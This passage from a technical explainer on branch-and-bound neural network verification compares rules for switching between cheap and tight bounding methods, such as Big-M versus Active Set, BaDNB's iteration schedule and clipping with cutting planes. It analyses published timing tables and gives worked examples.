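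| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1.60 | 31 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.32 | −1.36 | 37 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −1.20 | 63 | 19 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −1.12 | 255 | 44 | 5.8 |

After the fourth split the ratio exceeds 4, so the verifier switches to tight bounds. This reduces the estimated time for the rest of the branch from that of 255 cheap bounds to that of 177. In a sibling branch where every split gains 0.40, the ratio never exceeds 3, so the verifier uses only cheap bounds.

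The switch is permanent within the subtree, which avoids a problem with the average gain. The first tight bound after the switch rises by about 0.48, of which 0.40 comes from the change of method. Including this jump would double the average gain to 0.32 and make the tight method look unnecessary.

The rule also needs the lower limit of one subproblem per tree mentioned earlier. Suppose the parent's bound is −0.1 and the average gain is 0.4, so one more split should finish the proof. Without this limit, the formula gives subtrees of 1.4 and 0.2 subproblems and a ratio of 7.3, so the verifier would switch to the tight method where there is least to save.

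### What the rule saved

De Palma and colleagues compared this rule with using Active Set everywhere. Both versions ran Active Set for 100 iterations, and the stratified version used Big-M as its faster method. The search, properties and GPU were the same as in their other Active Set experiments.

| Network | Always Active Set: time (s) | Subproblems | Stratified: time (s) | Subproblems | Timed out (both) |
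|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 422 | 9,472 | 415 | 10,449 | 7% |
| Wide | 170 | 1,873 | 163 | 2,402 | 3% |
| Deep | 227 | 2,302 | 200 | 2,710 | 2% |

The stratified version bounded between 10% and 28% more subproblems in slightly less time. Excluding timeouts, the average time fell from 183 to 175 seconds on Base, from 64 to 57 on Wide and from 158 to 130 on Deep. The difference on Base is so small that it might disappear if the experiment were repeated.

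The savings were small partly because the verifier still used Active Set for most subproblems. The average time per subproblem, which lies between Big-M's and Active Set's, suggests that about 85% of subproblems got the tight bound on Base, 70% on Wide and 65% on Deep. These shares are rough because the time per subproblem also depends on how full the batches are. The savings were also small because the test set leaves out properties that are easy for every method, on which Big-M would save the most time.

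### Adding iterations instead of changing the relaxation

In BaDNB, De Palma and colleagues keep the same relaxation throughout and change only the number of iterations. They do this because each iteration improves a bound by less than the one before, and each split also tends to gain less as the search goes deeper. At some depth, more iterations become a better use of time than more splits.

BaDNB has a list of settings with increasing numbers of iterations and starts with the lowest. It measures what each setting achieves on a test subproblem, the first one it meets at a depth of four splits. It moves from one setting to the next when

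i < Δ · t/t′,

where Δ is now the improvement on the test subproblem from moving up one setting, and t and t′ are the times that the current and the next setting take. The average gain i comes from the subproblem with the lowest bound in the current batch.

Suppose the settings are 100, 200 and 400 iterations, and the test subproblem's bounds are −1.50, −1.38 and −1.30. Going from 100 to 200 iterations improves the bound by 0.12 and doubles the time, so BaDNB switches to 200 when the average gain falls below 0.06. It switches to 400 when the average gain falls below 0.04.

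This is more cautious than the break-even inequality, under which doubling the time is worthwhile as soon as i falls below 0.12. BaDNB's rule compares the gain per unit of time from one split with that from more iterations, but it counts a split as one bound computation even though there are two children to bound, so it keeps splitting for too long in a complete tree. The caution makes more sense in a narrow tree, where the verifier can discard one child of most splits and the number of subproblems doesn't double at each level.

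The next table compares BaDNB with the same search at a fixed number of iterations. Both compute the intermediate bounds only at the root.

| Network | Iterations | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timed out | Time per subproblem (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Fixed | 329 | 97,219 | 7% | 3.4 |
| Base | Adjusted | 309 | 38,497 | 7% | 8.0 |
| Wide | Fixed | 230 | 43,953 | 6% | 5.2 |
| Wide | Adjusted | 166 | 11,259 | 4% | 14.7 |
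| Deep | Fixed | 11.4 | 534 | 0% | 21.4 |
| Deep | Adjusted | 10.5 | 368 | 0% | 28.5 |

The average time fell by 6% on Base, 28% on Wide and 8% on Deep. De Palma and colleagues describe the result on Wide as a 40% reduction, but 40% is roughly the increase in speed (230/166 = 1.39).

Timeouts again obscure much of the effect in the overall averages. On Wide, two properties that had timed out no longer did. That alone would have lowered the average by 72 seconds, but it fell by only 65 because the other properties took slightly longer in total. On Base, the number of timeouts didn't change, but the average over settled properties fell by about a quarter, from 83 to 62 seconds, so the adjustment helped more than the overall averages suggest. On Deep, where nothing timed out, the search needed 31% fewer subproblems, but each took a third longer.

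### Escalating over a whole run

A verifier can apply the same idea to a whole property. It first tries a quick bound at the root, then optimises that bound, then starts to split, and turns to cutting planes or a mixed-integer solver if the search progresses slowly.

Suppose a stage takes t seconds and settles a share q of the properties that reach it, and that later stages would have taken T seconds on each of those. The stage saves time overall if

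qT > t.

If t is 2 seconds and T is 60, the stage only has to settle one property in thirty. However, T counts only the properties that the stage can settle, and these are usually the easy ones. If later stages would have needed only 5 seconds for them, the stage has to settle 40%. When the stage fails, later stages can still reuse its slopes and intermediate bounds.

α,β-CROWN has options for many of these stages. MathWorks, whose software can configure the verifier, lists settings for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The verifier splits the input region in batches of 1,000 and bounds the subproblems with CROWN's fixed slopes. The settings also name optimised slopes as an "enhanced" bounding method with a "patience" of 20. The patience is presumably how long the search runs, probably in seconds, before the verifier changes to the better method. Optimisation gets only 10 steps,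 half as many as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. At the expensive end, ADA Research documents an interface to α,β-CROWN with a setting for how many CPU cores its mixed-integer solvers may use, 28 by default.

The default setting for cuts, described earlier, adapts to the size of the network and of the verification problem, according to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. On the two largest benchmarks, this setting proved no more properties than the inferred cuts alone, but it took 7% longer on average on cifar100-2024 and 18% longer on tinyimagenet-2024.

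Zhou and colleagues tested inferred cuts on top of clipping. The times are averages over the properties that each version proved.

| Benchmark | Clipping: proved | Time (s) | Clipping and cuts: proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 22 | 28.2 | 27 | 46.5 |
| cifar10-resnet | 63 | 6.1 | 64 | 11.8 |
| cifar100-2024 | 126 | 6.6 | 131 | 8.2 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 140 | 9.5 | 144 | 10.5 |

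The extra properties were probably hard, which would explain some of the higher averages. They can't explain all of the increase on cifar10-resnet, where the total time spent on proved properties rose by 374 seconds and the limit was 300 seconds per property. If both versions proved the same 63 properties, the cuts slowed down some that clipping alone could already prove. A verifier could avoid part of this slowdown by trying clipping alone for a few seconds and adding cuts only if that fails.

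A verifier can also be selective within a subproblem. Zhou and colleagues calculate that applying the exact form of clipping to every neuron of one vision transformer would mean solving 152,000 small optimisation problems, so they apply it only to selected neurons in such networks.

nnenum, a verifier that Bak and colleagues published in 2020, combines methods differently. De Palma and colleagues describe it as pairing propagation and LP solvers with path enumeration, which follows sets of inputs through the network and divides them where a ReLU can be either active or inactive. It runs on a CPU. In the competition results that Zhou and colleagues collected, nnenum proved 139 collision-avoidance properties in 213 seconds, while α,β-CROWN without clipping proved 138 in 281 seconds. On nn4sys, nnenum proved 22 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 194. The results come from different years and machines,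 and a tool may be unable to read some of the networks, so they say little about the order of the stages. They do show that a CPU verifier with LPs could keep up on very small networks.

### When the gain at the root doesn't last

The stratified rule uses the root's Δ throughout, but the advantage of a tight relaxation shrinks further down the tree. In the three-ReLU network from the earlier sections, the joint constraint on the first two ReLUs raises the root bound from −0.75 to 0.25, a gain of 1. After a split on the first ReLU, the triangle LP gives −0.25 in both children and the joint constraint raises this to 0.25, a gain of only 0.5. After a split on the second ReLU as well, the LP gives the exact minimum, so the constraint adds nothing.

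Switching with an outdated Δ can slow verification. In the traced branch, the verifier switched at a bound of −1.12 based on an estimated gain of 0.4 from the tight method. If the true gain at that depth is 0.1, the tight method needs about 165 subproblems instead of 44. Each tight bound takes as long as four cheap ones, so the tight method takes as long as 660 cheap bounds, 2.6 times as long as staying with the cheap method.

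The verifier could guard against this by computing both bounds on the subproblem where it is about to switch. The extra cheap bound adds little computation compared with bounding a subtree of dozens or hundreds of subproblems. BaDNB's test at a depth of four partly serves this purpose, since it includes the effect of some splits, but it is a single measurement and the search may go much deeper.

The opposite error is also possible. Split multipliers and some inferred cuts don't tighten the bounds at the root, so the verifier would never switch to them, even if they would help deeper in the tree.

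### Batches with easy and hard subproblems

BaDNB runs the same number of iterations on every subproblem in a batch and chooses that number based on the subproblem with the lowest bound. Suppose that in a batch of 300, splitting barely improves the bound of one subproblem, while the other 299 are one split away from a proof. If that one subproblem has the lowest bound, BaDNB increases the number of iterations for all 300. Moving from 100 to 200 iterations then adds 30,000 iterations, of which only 100 go to that subproblem. If the subproblem with the lowest bound is making good progress, the number of iterations stays low even if splitting barely improves the bounds of most of the others.

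The stratified rule chooses a method for each subtree, so a batch may contain subproblems that need different methods, and the verifier then has to split it into two smaller batches. On the illustrative GPU from the earlier section, the fast method takes 20 milliseconds for any batch of up to 512 subproblems. Suppose the tight method takes 80 milliseconds for the same batch sizes. If 40 of 512 subproblems are hard, running the two groups one after the other takes 100 milliseconds, which is 20 milliseconds longer than using the tight method on all 512.

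Separating the groups saves time once there are enough subproblems to fill the GPU. With 5,120 subproblems, of which 400 are hard, bounding the two groups separately takes about 264 milliseconds, while using the tight method on all of them takes 800. The verifier could also collect hard subproblems until it has a full batch, though this delays some of them. For a small tree, using one method for each batch is simpler.

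### Problems that are hard from the start

If a property needs tight bounds on almost every subproblem, a verifier largely wastes the time it spends computing fast, loose bounds first. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, the 2022 paper that introduced MN-BaB, argues that searches with fast, imprecise bounds become less effective as networks get larger and harder to verify. But MN-BaB's slow results on CIFAR-10, described earlier, show the risk of computing tight bounds for properties that don't need them.

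In Zhou and colleagues' results, relaxed and complete clipping proved the same number of properties on lsnc, acasxu and nn4sys. Relaxed clipping took 1,415 seconds in total across the three benchmarks, and complete clipping took 3,099. A selector that picked the faster method for each benchmark would have taken 1,401 seconds, only 1% less than always using relaxed clipping. Choosing separately for each property might save more, but the totals don't show how much.

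On the larger quadrotor task, however, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking 29 hours. A pipeline that ran relaxed clipping for the full three days before switching to complete clipping would have needed 101 hours.

The simplest protection is to limit the time spent on relaxed clipping. One hour of it before switching to complete clipping would have added less than 4% to the 29 hours, even if complete clipping had to start again from the root. It would have added less if complete clipping could have continued with the remaining subproblems.

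A verifier could also run both methods side by side, each with half of the computing power. If each then runs at half speed, the total time is at most twice that of the faster method alone. The larger quadrotor task would take at most 58 hours. But on lsnc, where the two methods differed by only 14 seconds, running both would take longer than running the slower one alone. Running both makes sense only if one method might take more than twice as long as the other.

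### Learning which bound to use

De Palma and colleagues expect that future verifiers will have to predict whether a property needs tight bounds, and suggest machine learning as one way to do this. A wrong prediction would only slow verification, because both methods give valid bounds.

Collecting training data would take a lot of computation. To label a subproblem, both methods have to search the whole subtree below it so that their running times can be compared. The hardest subtrees, where the choice of method matters most, are also the most likely to time out before producing a label. A model trained on one kind of network might also predict poorly on another, since both the gain per split and the ratio of the methods' running times depend on the network and the hardware.

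Experiments on a related decision, which ReLU to split, suggest how strong a hand-written rule can be. Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to choose the splits, using the structure of the verified network as input. In 2021 De Palma and colleagues retrained this graph neural network to work with their proximal solver and compared it with two rules that need no training, BaBSR's score and BaDNB's quick test of a few candidates.

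| Rule for choosing splits | Base (s) | Wide (s) | Deep (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's score | 823 | 524 | 234 |
| Graph neural network | 634 | 275 | 88 |
| BaDNB's rule | 546 | 247 | 32 |

The learned rule was much better than BaBSR's score, but BaDNB's rule was faster on all three networks. De Palma and colleagues left out the part of Lu and Kumar's method that keeps training the learned rule during the search, because it had made little difference in the original work.

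BaDNB's rule has the advantage of trying its candidates on the actual subproblem instead of predicting their effect, and a selector of bounding methods could do the same. Computing a fast bound and a tight bound on a few subproblems at different depths would measure Δ directly. A learned selector would have to beat this simple test by enough to justify training it.
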